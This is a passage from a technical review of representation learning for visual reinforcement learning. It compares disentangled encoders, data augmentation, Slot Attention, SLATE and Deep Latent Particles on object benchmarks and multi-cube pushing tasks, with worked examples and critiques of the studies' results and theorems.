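Suppose the listed values are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A cube is at position 0.5, and its unfamiliar colour produces a value of 3. With separate latents, the memory changes the colour to 1 and leaves the position at 0.5. If the encoder had rotated the two factors by 45 degrees, it would output 2.47 and −1.77, which the memory would change to 1 and −1. Undoing the rotation would then give a position of 0, so the correction would have changed the position as well as the colour. Separation matters here because the memory, unlike an MLP, treats each latent on its own.

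The method still depends on the encoder. If an unfamiliar colour also shifts the position latent, the memory will return a familiar but wrong position. Montero and colleagues found errors of this kind in highly disentangled encoders. Restoring each latent to a familiar value also does not guarantee a familiar scene, because the 12 lists allow nearly nine trillion combinations.

The ablations raise doubts about the proposed explanation. Batra and Sukhatme's original autoencoder both separates factors and snaps each latent to a listed value. They compared it with BioAE, which separates factors about equally well on standard benchmarks but has no memory of listed values. On the walking task, BioAE started well under changed conditions and then slowly got worse, which suggests that separation alone was not enough. But reducing β from 100 to as little as 1, which blends many listed values instead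 of retrieving one, had little or no effect on generalisation and improved performance in training. The benefit may therefore come from keeping each latent within a familiar range. Batra and Sukhatme did not compute a disentanglement score, because the true factors in these tasks are unknown, and relied on images decoded while changing one latent at a time.

### Disentanglement and data augmentation

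Data augmentation, which trains an agent on altered copies of its images, is the main alternative to all three methods. It directly teaches the agent which changes to ignore, but an engineer has to choose the alterations. SVEA, for example, overlaid photographs of other scenes on the training images.

Batra and Sukhatme compared ALDA with SVEA on four control tasks. They changed the images but not the task, using either extreme new colours or a video background with a shaking camera. ALDA beat DARLA and two other methods that use no augmentation. It matched SVEA in some cases but did not surpass it overall. The shaking camera and video background severely reduced every method's performance.

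Batra and Sukhatme argue that the photographs probably made the training images similar to the test images. When they gave SVEA only mild colour changes instead, it did worse than ALDA on the extreme colours and equally well with the shaking camera. Augmentation is therefore a strong choice when engineers can anticipate the change. An encoder that keeps irrelevant factors in separate latents has the advantage of retaining information for later tasks, such as colour when a robot that has learned to stack blue cubes must stack red ones.

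They also present a proof that successful augmentation is itself a weak form of disentanglement. They argue that if irrelevant changes never affect the critic's estimates, no latent can mix relevant and irrelevant factors. But the proof considers one latent at a time, while the critic takes all the latents as input together. If one latent is size + colour and another is size − colour, their sum depends only on size, so the critic can ignore colour even though both latents contain it. Augmentation can therefore make a policy robust without disentangling its representation.

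More recent work combines the two approaches. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides the representation into a task-relevant and a task-irrelevant part, a coarser division than one feature per factor, and gives only the task-relevant part to the policy. That part must stay the same when the image is altered, and must help predict its own next value after an action.

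Over five control tasks, Wang and colleagues' agent averaged 924 with extreme new colours, compared with 889 for SVEA. With the most distracting video backgrounds, it averaged 703, compared with 470 for SVEA. Some of this gain may come from augmentation, because the agent trained with two kinds of altered image. On the same video test, SGQN, which learns to mask out irrelevant pixels without dividing the representation, averaged 748. Wang and colleagues did not compare their agent with TED, CMID or ALDA.

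## The object-slot benchmark: pre-trained slots against other encoders in reinforcement learning

DARLA, the robot-finger encoders, TED, CMID and ALDA give the policy a single vector, which has no natural place for an additional object. Slots remove that restriction. Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, compared pre-trained slots with other encoders on five tasks. Slots helped greatly when the agent had to find the odd one out among several objects. They made little difference when the agent had to reach a fixed target, and only one of the pre-trained slot models worked when the agent had to push an object. The results depended heavily on which policy network processed the slots.

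### How Slot Attention divides an image

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the most widely used way of computing slots. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each describing one small region and its position. Slot Attention then groups these features:

1. It draws a random starting value for each slot from one learned normal distribution.
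2. It computes how well each feature i matches each slot j. The match Mᵢⱼ is the dot product of the feature's key and the slot's query, divided by the square root of their length.
3. It converts each feature's matches into shares with a softmax over the slots, so that slot j receives the share exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ). The shares of each feature add up to 1.
4. For each slot, it averages the features' values, weighted by the slot's shares.
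5. A small recurrent network combines this average with the slot's previous value. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat, usually three times in all.

In ordinary attention, the weights add up to 1 over the inputs, so two slots could both concentrate on the same cube. Here they add up to 1 over the slots. Researchers say that the slots compete, because one can gain a larger share of a feature only if another's share shrinks.

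Suppose each feature is a single number. Two patches of a red cube have the features 2 and 1, a patch of a blue cube has the feature −2, and the slots start at 0.5 and −0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, let the keys and values equal the features, let the queries equal the slots, and let each slot become its weighted average. The first red patch has a match score of 2 × 0.5 = 1 with slot 1 and 2 × (−0.1) = −0.2 with slot 2, so slot 1 gets a share of e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻⁰·²) = 0.77. Slot 1 gets 0.65 of the second red patch and 0.23 of the blue patch. Its new value is (0.77 × 2 + 0.65 × 1 − 0.23 × 2) / (0.77 + 0.65 + 0.23) = 1.05.

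| Round | Slot 1's share of red patch (2) | Slot 1's share of red patch (1) | Slot 1's share of blue patch (−2) | New slot 1 | New slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 1.05 | −0.53 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 1.46 | −1.42 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.95 | 0.003 | 1.51 | −1.84 |

After three rounds, slot 1 is close to the average of the two red patches and slot 2 is approaching the blue patch. If both slots had started at the same value, every share would have been 0.5, and both slots would have ended at ⅓, the average of all three patches. Random starting values prevent this. Because these values all come from the same distribution, an engineer can also use more slots in testing than in training.

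Nothing in these steps refers to objects, so the model learns to find them by being trained to reconstruct the image. A decoder draws each slot separately and outputs a colour and a mask value for every pixel. A softmax over the slots turns the mask values into weights, and the reconstruction is the weighted sum of the slots' pictures. The decoder is too weak to draw a whole scene from one slot, so the easiest way to reduce the error is to use each slot for one simple region. On computer-generated scenes with up to six plain solids, Locatello and colleagues measured 98.8% agreement between the slots' masks and the true objects, on a scale where 0 is chance. An MLP in place of Slot Attention reached 60.4%.

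### What IODINE and SLATE assume

*Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference* (Greff, Lopez Kaufman and colleagues, 2019) introduced IODINE, a slot-based model that predates Slot Attention. IODINE starts with a guess for every slot, decodes the slots into an image and compares it with the real one. A refinement network then uses the errors, and gradients that indicate how each slot should change, to correct the guesses. Each correction requires another forward and backward pass through the decoder, which makes IODINE slow.

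IODINE treats each pixel as coming from one of several independent sources, all rendered by the same decoder. It is also a VAE, so a KL penalty applies to every slot, as it does to the latents of a β-VAE. This biases it towards separating factors within a slot as well as separating objects into slots. When Greff and colleagues trained an ordinary VAE on scenes with several objects, its latents mixed factors and objects, whereas in IODINE changing one latent changed one property of one object.

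*Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose* (Singh, Deng and Ahn, 2021) introduces SLATE, which keeps Slot Attention but replaces the decoder. A weak decoder blurs details, while a strong one can draw the entire scene from a single slot, which removes the reason to separate objects. And if the decoder draws each slot separately and adds up the pictures, one object's appearance can't depend on another's. SLATE therefore converts the image into a sequence of discrete codes, one per patch, and trains a transformer to predict each code from the slots and the preceding codes. SLATE assumes less than IODINE about how objects combine into an image, but its slots have to be useful to a network that reads them through attention, which may matter when a policy reads them the same way.

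### Five tasks and twelve inputs

Yoon and colleagues built four tasks from flat shapes on a plain background. The agent controls a red ball that moves up, down, left or right, and it receives a reward only on success:

- **Object goal:** touch the blue square before any of three other objects.
- **Object interaction:** push the blue square into a corner past two other squares.
- **Object comparison:** touch the one object among four that has no duplicate.
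- **Property comparison:** touch the one object with a unique colour or a unique shape, such as the only triangle.

The comparison tasks used only squares and triangles in blue and green. The target changed from episode to episode, so the agent could not succeed by memorising what the target looked like. In a fifth task, object reaching, a simulated robot had to touch a blue cube with one finger before touching any other cube. The agent received no joint angles and had to infer the finger's position from the image.

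Each encoder represented an image as a single vector, a grid of vectors with one for each region, or a set of slots. For the flat tasks, the pre-trained encoders learned from the same million images of randomly placed shapes. An attention network pooled the regions or slots, while single vectors generally went through an MLP. Every policy trained for two million steps with PPO. The table gives the average success rate over three random seeds. The true state lists each object's colour, shape, size and position. MAE is an autoencoder trained to fill in hidden patches of an image.

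| Input to the policy | Form | Goal | Interaction | Object comparison | Property comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | List of objects | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.973 | 0.968 |
| CNN, trained with the policy | One vector | 0.987 | 0.784 | 0.225 | 0.232 |
| VAE | One vector | 0.674 | 0.340 | 0.386 | 0.387 |
| MAE summary | One vector | 0.448 | 0.129 | 0.209 | 0.206 |
| SLATE-CNN | One vector | 0.905 | 0.409 | 0.249 | 0.230 |
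| CNN grid, trained with the policy | Regions | 0.976 | 0.291 | 0.192 | 0.189 |
| MAE patches | Regions | 0.901 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.219 |
| Several CNNs, trained with the policy | Slots | 0.974 | 0.490 | 0.537 | 0.567 |
| SLATE | Slots | 0.985 | 0.787 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Slot Attention | Slots | 0.983 | 0.000 | 0.975 | 0.947 |
| Slot Attention, larger | Slots | 0.986 | 0.047 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| IODINE | Slots | 0.916 | 0.003 | 0.698 | 0.624 |

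On the goal task, an ordinary convolutional network trained on reward did as well as the best slots. It also matched SLATE on the pushing task, where even a perfect agent would sometimes fail because the other squares can block every path. Differences of a few points mean little with three seeds. For example, SLATE first scored 0.985 on the goal task, but 0.937 when the team measured it again under the same conditions for a later test.

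On the comparison tasks, the gap between encoders was far too wide for noise to explain. An agent that touches one of the four objects at random succeeds 25% of the time, and most encoders without slots did no better. The region-based encoders are the most useful control because their policies also used attention. Their failure means that attention over just any set of vectors was not enough. The regions follow a fixed grid, so one region may contain half an object or parts of two.

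The property task is also relevant to disentanglement inside a slot. None of these encoders is guaranteed to store colour and shape separately, and Slot Attention and SLATE have no penalty that encourages it. The policies still solved the task, but with two colours and two shapes there were only four kinds of object to tell apart. When Yoon and colleagues added more colours, shapes and sizes, every agent learned more slowly. On the hardest version of property comparison, even the agent given the true state failed within two million steps.

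Slots improved sample efficiency on the comparison tasks too, but the ordinary convolutional network learned faster than SLATE on the pushing task. These learning curves don't count the million images used in pre-training, though all four flat tasks used the same pre-trained encoder.

Slots had an advantage in crowded scenes even when the task did not require the agent to compare objects. When the goal task had six objects instead of four, SLATE still succeeded 95% of the time, while the convolutional network's success rate fell from 98.5% to 74.6%. The VAE solved the goal and pushing tasks almost perfectly when the target was the only object, but its success rate on pushing fell to 34.5% with just three objects.

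On the robot task, Yoon and colleagues compared only SLATE, the convolutional network, the VAE and the true state. SLATE learned faster and reached a higher success rate than the other two encoders, although its slots sometimes split objects and did not capture the finger accurately. Imperfect slots can evidently still be useful. The flat tasks are closer to a best case for slots, because the researchers deliberately chose scenes that slot models could divide correctly.

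### The same slots with a different policy network

To find out how much the policy network contributed, Yoon and colleagues kept SLATE's slots and replaced the attention network with an MLP:

| Policy network | Goal | Interaction | Object comparison | Property comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.985 | 0.787 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| MLP | 0.900 | 0.030 | 0.238 | 0.229 |

With the MLP, slots lost their entire advantage on the comparison tasks. This experiment alone cannot show whether the MLP failed because of the slots' arbitrary order or because it has no built-in way of comparing objects.

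A further test used two other networks whose output does not depend on the order of the objects. Deep Sets processes each object separately and adds up the results, while a Relational Network does the same for every pair of objects.

| Task and input | Attention | Deep Sets | Relational Network | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property comparison, true state | 0.968 | 0.880 | 0.870 | – |
| Property comparison, SLATE | 0.980 | 0.513 | 0.150 | 0.229 |
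| Property comparison, larger Slot Attention | 0.970 | 0.650 | 0.410 | – |
| Interaction, true state | 0.027 | 0.697 | 0.317 | 0.795 |
| Interaction, SLATE | 0.787 | 0.103 | 0.093 | 0.030 |
| Interaction, larger Slot Attention | 0.047 | 0.273 | 0.087 | – |

On property comparison with SLATE's slots, Deep Sets did better than the MLP but much worse than attention, so part of attention's gain over the MLP probably comes from ignoring the order of the slots. Comparing pairs of slots is not enough to produce the rest, since the Relational Network does that and scored below the MLP. Some of the difference may also come from tuning, because Yoon and colleagues chose the number of attention layers separately for each task and encoder but took the settings for Deep Sets and the Relational Network from earlier papers.

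The pushing results are harder to interpret. An agent given the true state succeeded only 2.7% of the time with an attention policy, compared with 79.5% with an MLP. Slot Attention's failure on this task therefore does not prove that its slots lacked the necessary information. Its success rate also rose from 4.7% to 27.3% with Deep Sets. Yoon and colleagues suggest that SLATE works well with an attention policy because its own decoder is a transformer. The results fit this explanation, but SLATE's decoder also predicts discrete codes, while Slot Attention's reconstructs pixels. A direct test would give both decoders the same target and change only the type of network.

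Common measures of slot quality did not identify the best encoder either. SLATE had the lowest segmentation score and the largest reconstruction error of the four pre-trained slot models on every flat task, yet it gave the best results overall. The four models' segmentation scores all lay between 0.91 and 0.94, so this comparison provides little evidence about encoders that segment badly.

### More objects and unfamiliar colours

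Agents with slots still performed well when the number of objects changed. SLATE agents trained on odd-one-out problems with four objects succeeded 95.0% of the time with four objects and 92.3% with six. On property comparison, their success rate fell from 92.7% to 91.3%. The agent given the true state, which also used an attention policy on these tasks, did nearly as well.

On the goal task, slots gave no advantage when the number of distractors rose from three in training to five in testing. SLATE scored 0.907 and the convolutional network 0.910. The network therefore probably did poorly with six objects in the earlier experiment because it had trouble learning in crowded scenes, not because it had trouble transferring to them.

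New colours had little effect on the goal and pushing tasks, where only the distractors changed. On the comparison tasks they affected the objects that the agent had to compare, and success fell sharply:

| Input | Object comparison, no new colours | One new | Two new | Property comparison, no new colours | One new | Two new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 0.933 | 0.480 | 0.183 | 0.943 | 0.663 | 0.293 |
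| SLATE | 0.950 | 0.637 | 0.647 | 0.927 | 0.593 | 0.590 |
| Slot Attention | 0.937 | 0.600 | 0.377 | 0.920 | 0.513 | 0.357 |
| Slot Attention, larger | 0.930 | 0.923 | 0.650 | 0.957 | 0.453 | 0.443 |

The true state transfers worse than slots computed from pixels, even though its information is perfect, probably because it represents each colour by its place in the list blue, green, yellow, red, cyan, pink, brown. If counting starts at 0, the policy trained on the values 0 and 1, and then received 4 for cyan and 5 for pink.

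Suppose the policy had learned to compare two colours a and b by computing 4(a − ½)(b − ½). This works for blue and green, giving 1 when the colours match and −1 when they differ. For cyan and pink it gives 4 × 3.5 × 4.5 = 63, which is positive, so the policy would treat them as matching. For blue and pink it gives −9, which has the correct sign. This rule is only an illustration, but it is consistent with the larger drop when both colours were new. The integer codes are also arbitrary, since nothing about pink makes it five times as far from blue as green is. The collapse is therefore evidence against using integer codes for categories, and does not show that slots contain better information than the true state.

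Cyan and pink were also absent from the encoders' training images, so this is an encoder shift (OOD2). Two further experiments with SLATE help to locate the failure. In the first, Yoon and colleagues tested property comparison with red and yellow, which the encoder had trained on but the policy had not. Success was 56.7%, no better than the 59.0% with colours new to both. The second used new shapes, and training the encoder on them seemed to help somewhat (66.3% against 52.7%), although the 52.7% result varied widely between runs.

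In the other experiment, they trained the policy on colours and shapes that were absent from the encoder's training data. Success was 90.0% on property comparison and 96.3% on object comparison. SLATE's slots therefore still contained most of the information the task required, and most of the drop in success came from the policy. It had learned to compare blue with green but had not learned a general rule for "same" and "different". The simpler models that Lippl and Stachenfeld analysed have the same limitation.

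### How slots change when the scene does

A policy can ignore an unfamiliar object only if that object does not change the other slots. Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, tested for such changes without an agent. They trained 250 models, using four slot-based methods (including Slot Attention) and two kinds of VAE, on five sets of synthetic images. They then trained small networks to predict each object's properties from the frozen representations.

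In one group of tests, a single object had an unfamiliar colour or shape, or a texture copied from Hokusai's *Great Wave*. The slot models usually still separated the objects, though new textures sometimes reduced accuracy. Predictions for the unchanged objects were barely affected, but those for the altered object were often much worse. The agents' results fit this pattern. Recolouring the distractors did little harm on the goal task because the target's slot could stay the same, but a comparison task depends on the altered slots.

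The effects of changes to the whole scene were less predictable. Covering part of the image with a grey square, or adding more objects, only slightly affected how well the models separated objects, but cropping the image and enlarging the remainder often made separation much worse. All these changes made predictions of object properties worse, by amounts that varied with the model and the change. Cropping and enlarging an image resembles moving an agent's camera closer, so slots trained from one viewpoint may fail from another.

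Dittadi and colleagues also retrained the predictors on the altered images. This gave no clear improvement when one object had changed and only a slight one when the whole scene had, so the problem lay partly in the slots, not only in the predictors. Policies using SLATE succeeded when retrained on unfamiliar objects, which looks more encouraging, but they only had to distinguish two flat shapes in two colours. The VAEs provide no firm comparison, because predictions based on them were often close to what a predictor could achieve without the image.

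All five image sets were synthetic, with properties that varied independently. More recent agents use particles, which store position explicitly, or slots built on pretrained features. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) found such slots most useful for answering questions about new combinations when data or computation was limited.

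### Later agents on the same tasks

Three later studies reused these tasks with agents that learn a world model. Slots had a smaller advantage on some tasks because the competing agents were stronger. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) reran all five tasks with the original SLATE encoders. Its agent learned faster than the competing agents on both comparison tasks but only matched them on pushing. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026) found that EfficientZeroV2, a planning agent without slots, learned the robot task about as fast as the paper's slot-based agent.

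In Nishimoto and Matsubara's (2025) *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, the slot-based agent had a success rate of 86.7% on the robot task, against 77.2% for the best world model without slots. The two were almost equal on the goal task, at 73.7% and 72.7%, but the slot-based agent led on pushing, with 33.3% against 15.6%. All three studies again used only three seeds.

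Nishimoto and Matsubara also removed parts of their agent one at a time on two button-pressing tasks from another benchmark. Adding slots to the world model alone improved performance only marginally. Using policy and value networks that applied attention to the slots improved it noticeably, and adding a mechanism that reduced the weight of irrelevant slots improved it substantially.

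## Pushing cubes from pixels: training on three objects and testing on more

Most agents in the object-slot benchmark had to touch or push a single target. Haramati and colleagues set a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm must push every cube on a table to its own goal position. Their agent learned this from camera images of three cubes and then worked, less reliably, with up to six. A comparison agent that received each image as one vector failed with two or more cubes. Later experiments suggest that separate object descriptions and an attention-based policy both contributed, but the original comparison changed both at once.

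### Deep Latent Particles

The encoder is Deep Latent Particles (DLP), a variational autoencoder whose latents form a set of "particles", each describing a small region of the image. Daniel and Tamar (2022), in *Unsupervised Image Representation Learning with Deep Latent Particles*, gave each particle a position and an appearance. The follow-up, *DDLP* (2023), added scale, depth and transparency:

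| Attribute | Numbers | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 2 | Horizontal and vertical coordinates in the image |
| Scale | 2 | Width and height of a box around the particle |
| Depth | 1 | Which particle is in front when two overlap |
| Transparency | 1 | How much the particle contributes to the picture |
| Appearance | 4 (in the cube experiments) | Learned features of how the region looks |

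With 24 particles, this makes 240 numbers per image. One further particle describes the background, and the agent discards it.

A convolutional network proposes likely positions for particles. The encoder then places the particles, crops the region around each one and encodes its appearance. The decoder draws each particle as a small, partly transparent patch at its encoded position. The VAE's KL penalty keeps the particles near the proposed positions. Because neither the particles nor the proposals have an order, the penalty compares each particle with its nearest proposal and each proposal with its nearest particle.

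The decoder keeps position separate from appearance, because it would paste the patches in the wrong places if the encoder stored mixtures of position and colour in the two position entries. Nothing similar separates the four appearance features from one another, so they may mix colour with orientation. Each object is also not guaranteed to get exactly one particle.

### The Entity Interaction Transformer

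The agent receives images from a front and a side camera, along with images of the goal from the same two viewpoints. Nothing in the particles indicates which ones show the same cube. The policy network, called the Entity Interaction Transformer (EIT), has to work this out through attention:

1. Self-attention relates every particle in the current images to all the others, including those from the other camera.
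2. Cross-attention relates the current images to the goal. The current particles supply the queries and the goal particles supply the keys and values, so a particle on the red cube can retrieve the red cube's goal position.
3. A second round of self-attention combines this information across particles, which matters when one cube blocks another.
4. A single learned query pools the particles into one vector, and an MLP turns this vector into a movement of the gripper.

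The learning algorithm also trains a critic, or Q-function, to estimate the value of each action. The critic uses the same architecture but takes the action as an extra particle, so attention can relate the action to each cube. When Haramati and colleagues instead added the action after the pooling step, the agent learned more slowly from true positions and failed to learn from images within the training budget.

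In the main experiments, the simulator calculated the reward from the cubes' true distances to their goals, so the agent acted from images but did not learn from images alone. When the reward came from the particles instead, the success rate with three cubes dropped from 0.919 to 0.580.

### Comparison with a single vector and with SMORL

The single-vector agent used an MLP policy and a VAE that compressed each image into 256 numbers. The other comparison was SMORL, from *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (2020). SMORL picks one object in the goal image, spends a fixed time trying to move it into place, then goes on to the next unsolved one. This reduces the problem to moving single objects, but ignores that moving one can disturb another.

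All the agents learned to push one cube, though the single-vector agents needed more experience. With more than one cube, the image-based single-vector agent did not learn at all. The table gives success rates for the others, where success means every cube ends close to its goal.

| Agent and input | Two cubes | Three cubes | Three cubes, adjacent goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIT, true positions | 0.991 | 0.978 | 0.963 |
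| SMORL, true positions | 0.980 | 0.932 | 0.716 |
| EIT, images | 0.968 | 0.919 | 0.710 |

In the last column, agents trained on random goals had to place three cubes side by side, where pushing one cube into position can dislodge its neighbour. SMORL's score fell by 22 percentage points even with perfect information, which is consistent with it neglecting interactions between objects. The EIT's score fell by 21 points with images but by less than 2 with true positions, so its errors probably came mostly from imprecise perception.

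A task with a narrow corridor tested interactions more directly. Only one cube fits across the corridor, so the cube that belongs at the far end has to go in first. On this task, the EIT working from images clearly beat SMORL, which was given true positions.

The agent also learned to turn two T-shaped blocks to a goal orientation. Particles have no entry for orientation, so the policy must have extracted it from the appearance features. Giving each object its own particles evidently helped, even though not every relevant property had its own entry.

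### From three cubes to six, and sorting twelve

For the main test of compositional generalisation, Haramati and colleagues trained an agent on three cubes, with colours drawn from a set of six, and changed the number of cubes without further training:

| Cubes in the test | All cubes at their goals | Share of cubes at their goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.973 | 0.973 |
| 2 | 0.963 | 0.981 |
| 3 (as in training) | 0.838 | 0.942 |
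| 4 | 0.723 | 0.912 |
| 5 | 0.570 | 0.876 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.826 |

The first measure exaggerates the decline, because one misplaced cube makes the whole attempt fail. If the agent still placed each cube correctly 94.2% of the time, independently of the others, it would place all six correctly in 0.942⁶ = 70% of attempts. By this estimate, 14 of the 44 points lost between three and six cubes come from requiring more cubes to be placed correctly, and the other 30 from the agent placing each cube less reliably.

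The architecture accepts any number of particles, but agents had to train on three cubes to handle larger numbers well. For agents trained on one cube, the average distance of the worst-placed cube from its goal rose from 0.017 with one cube to 0.256 with two. For agents trained on two, it rose from 0.024 with two cubes to 0.091 with three and 0.292 with six. For an agent trained on three, it was only 0.090 with six.

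In another demonstration, an agent trained on one red, one green and one blue cube faced a table with twelve cubes, four of each colour, and a goal image with three. It gathered the cubes of each colour around that colour's goal position. The paper shows this in images but gives no success rate. The task is also more lenient than the six-cube test, since the cubes only have to end up near a shared point.

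Replacing the cubes with star-shaped objects reduced the agent's success rate only from 0.919 to 0.902, but replacing them with blocks twice as long and twice as wide reduced it to 0.026. Making the cubes ten times heavier reduced it only to 0.881, probably because the policy chooses a new movement at every step and can correct for a cube that moves less than usual.

Unexpectedly, success was lower with colours new only to the policy (0.379) than with colours also new to the encoder (0.550). The encoder maps each unfamiliar colour to the nearest familiar one, for example brown to green. Haramati and colleagues suggest that success depends more on whether the colours in a scene remain distinguishable than on whether each is familiar. If the encoder maps two cubes to the same colour, the policy cannot match them to their goals.

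### The theorem on varying numbers of objects

Haramati and colleagues also prove a theorem about when a Q-function that is accurate for a few objects stays accurate for more. It assumes that the optimal Q-function has the same form for every number of objects N:

Q*(s₁, …, s_N, a) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Σⱼ α*(sᵢ, sⱼ, a) v*(sⱼ, a) / Σⱼ α*(sᵢ, sⱼ, a) ]

Here sᵢ is the state of object i, a is the action, v* is the value of a single object, and α* is a positive weight for how much object j matters to object i. This expression is a layer of self-attention followed by an average.

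Suppose that a learned Q-function has this form too, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every number of objects from 1 to M, its values are within ε of the optimal ones and its normalised attention weights are within δ. Its error with M + k objects is then at most

3ε + (3(M + k) + 2)δ / (1 − γ), for k from 1 to M − 1.

For an agent trained on M = 3 objects and tested on k = 2 more, with ε = 0.01, δ = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.03 + 17 × 0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.20. The highest possible value is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so the guarantee is tight. But this guarantee depends on extremely accurate attention weights. With δ = 0.01 the bound is 17, and with δ above about 0.06 it exceeds 100 and is useless. A second version of the theorem replaces the condition on the weights with a requirement that the values of any two objects differ by at least λ. With λ = 1 and the other numbers unchanged,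 its bound is 68.

The proof limits k because it splits the objects into a group of M and a group containing the k new objects and one old one. Neither group may be larger than M, so for an agent trained on three cubes, the guarantee covers at most five. It does not cover the tests with six and twelve cubes.

The assumption has a more basic problem. For a single object, the formula reduces to Q* = v*. For several objects, it is a weighted average of single-object values, so it can never be lower than the lowest of them. Pushing appears to break this rule. Suppose a cube starts 10 centimetres from its goal and the arm moves it 1 centimetre per step. Its distances add up to 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55. A second cube at the same distance has to wait ten steps, so its total is 100 + 55 = 155. The average penalty is 105, although the penalty for either cube alone would be 55. Discounting changes these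 numbers but not the conclusion.

The EIT also has more layers than the formula. The theorem therefore gives a reason to try attention but doesn't explain the results. Haramati and colleagues point out that the average return fell roughly linearly as they added cubes, in line with the bound. But even a perfect agent's return would fall, because one arm would have more cubes to move.

### Linear relation networks

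In an earlier study, *Compositional Multi-Object Reinforcement Learning with Linear Relation Networks*, Mambelli, Träuble and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated three-fingered robot to bring one specified cube to a target, with two other cubes as distractors. The agents received true positions. Agents with an attention network did worse with any other number of cubes, even with no distractors, and failed completely when the researchers added more than two.

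Their alternative compares each object only with the goal:

z = LayerNorm( f( Σᵢ g(oᵢ, o_goal) ) )

The small network g processes each cube or finger together with the goal, f is a linear layer, and the policy acts on z. With nine cubes and three fingers, this takes 12 comparisons, while a version that compares all pairs takes 169. The sum tends to grow with the number of objects, and layer normalisation compensates by subtracting the mean of the sum's entries and dividing by their standard deviation. For example, both (2, 4, 6) and (4, 8, 12) become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). When the researchers averaged the comparisons instead of summing them, the agent still learned the task but did worse as the number of cubes rose.

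With layer normalisation, performance showed no relevant drop with up to nine distractors. Training with one distractor was enough, whereas the version that compares all pairs needed two. This result is better than the EIT's, but the problem is easier because an additional distractor hardly changes what the robot should do, while in the pushing task the robot must also move each additional cube. Mambelli and colleagues suggest handling several goals one after another, as SMORL does, but this could fail in the same way when objects interact.

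The two studies used different attention networks, learning algorithms and tasks, so we can't tell from them why attention failed in one and partly succeeded in the other. They do show that a policy that can take any number of objects as input may still be unable to handle them.

### What caused the advantage

The single-vector agent in the original comparison differed from the EIT agent in three ways at once:

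| | Single-vector agent | EIT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of one image | One vector of 256 numbers | 24 particles of 10 numbers |
| Policy network | MLP | Attention |
| Images used to train the encoder | One, two or three cubes | Six cubes |

The representations have almost the same number of entries, so their size cannot explain the gap. The comparison also doesn't show that dividing a representation by object is better than dividing it by attribute factor, because the VAE used β = 10⁻¹⁰, a value so small that training barely encourages disentanglement.

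The policy network clearly mattered. With three cubes, the EIT working from images did better than an MLP that received the true positions. The encoder mattered too. When Haramati and colleagues replaced the particles with slots from Slot Attention, the EIT did as well with one cube but had a success rate of about 0% with two. Both cubes often ended up in the same slot, and the agent learned to push them to the midpoint between their goals.

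Qi, Haramati and colleagues (2024), in *EC-Diffuser*, compared more inputs with a fixed policy network. Their agent learned from demonstrations, using a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until it has produced a sequence of future particles and actions. The success rates were:

| Input | One cube | Two cubes | Three cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | 0.985 | 0.963 | 0.916 |
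| Particles | 0.948 | 0.917 | 0.894 |
| Slots | 0.934 | 0.364 | 0.255 |
| Single vector | 0.829 | 0.089 | 0.008 |

This is stronger evidence for separating objects, although a policy that receives one vector per image also has little to apply attention to. In a simulated kitchen, policies using slots completed an average of 3.34 of four tasks, compared with 3.03 for those using particles. Qi and colleagues could not tell whether the slots corresponded to the relevant objects.

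Particles and attention were not enough for learning from demonstrations. An EIT trained to copy the demonstrated actions directly had a success rate of only 0.141 with three cubes. The order in which the cubes are pushed varies between demonstrations, and a policy that can output only one action per situation may produce a compromise between the different orders. A diffusion model can generate actions that follow one of them.

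Qi and colleagues again trained the particle encoder on images of six cubes, so its success with six cubes in the test was no evidence that it could cope with an unfamiliar number. In *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion*, Haramati, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage by training both the encoder and the policy on scenes with three cubes. The table compares the percentage of attempts in which all cubes reached their goals.

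| Agent, trained on three cubes | Cubes in the encoder's images | 3 cubes | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIT, reinforcement learning | 6 | 84 | 72 | 57 | 40 |
| EC-Diffuser | 6 | 83 | 63 | 45 | 24 |
| 2026 agent, images | 3 | 64 | 38 | 19 | 10 |
| 2026 agent, true positions | – | 83 | 65 | 49 | 26 |

Some transfer remained, but less than in the earlier studies. The 2026 task is also harder, since the arm has to pick cubes up as well as push them, and the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings with a reward only for reaching the complete goal. The last row shows that much of the decline is unrelated to vision. Working from images lowered the agent's performance by 18 points with three cubes and about 30 with five, so the encoder probably had some trouble with the extra cubes. At test time the researchers also raised the number of particles per camera from 20 to as many as 30,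 which requires knowing in advance that there will be more objects.

The same study allows a fairer comparison with single vectors, because both encoders trained on the same images. With three cubes and the same learning algorithm, an entity-based agent given true positions succeeded 51.5% of the time, and a single-vector agent 34.3%. When the agents worked from images, the rates fell to 25.0% and 0%, respectively. Processing the objects separately therefore helped even when the agents were given true positions.

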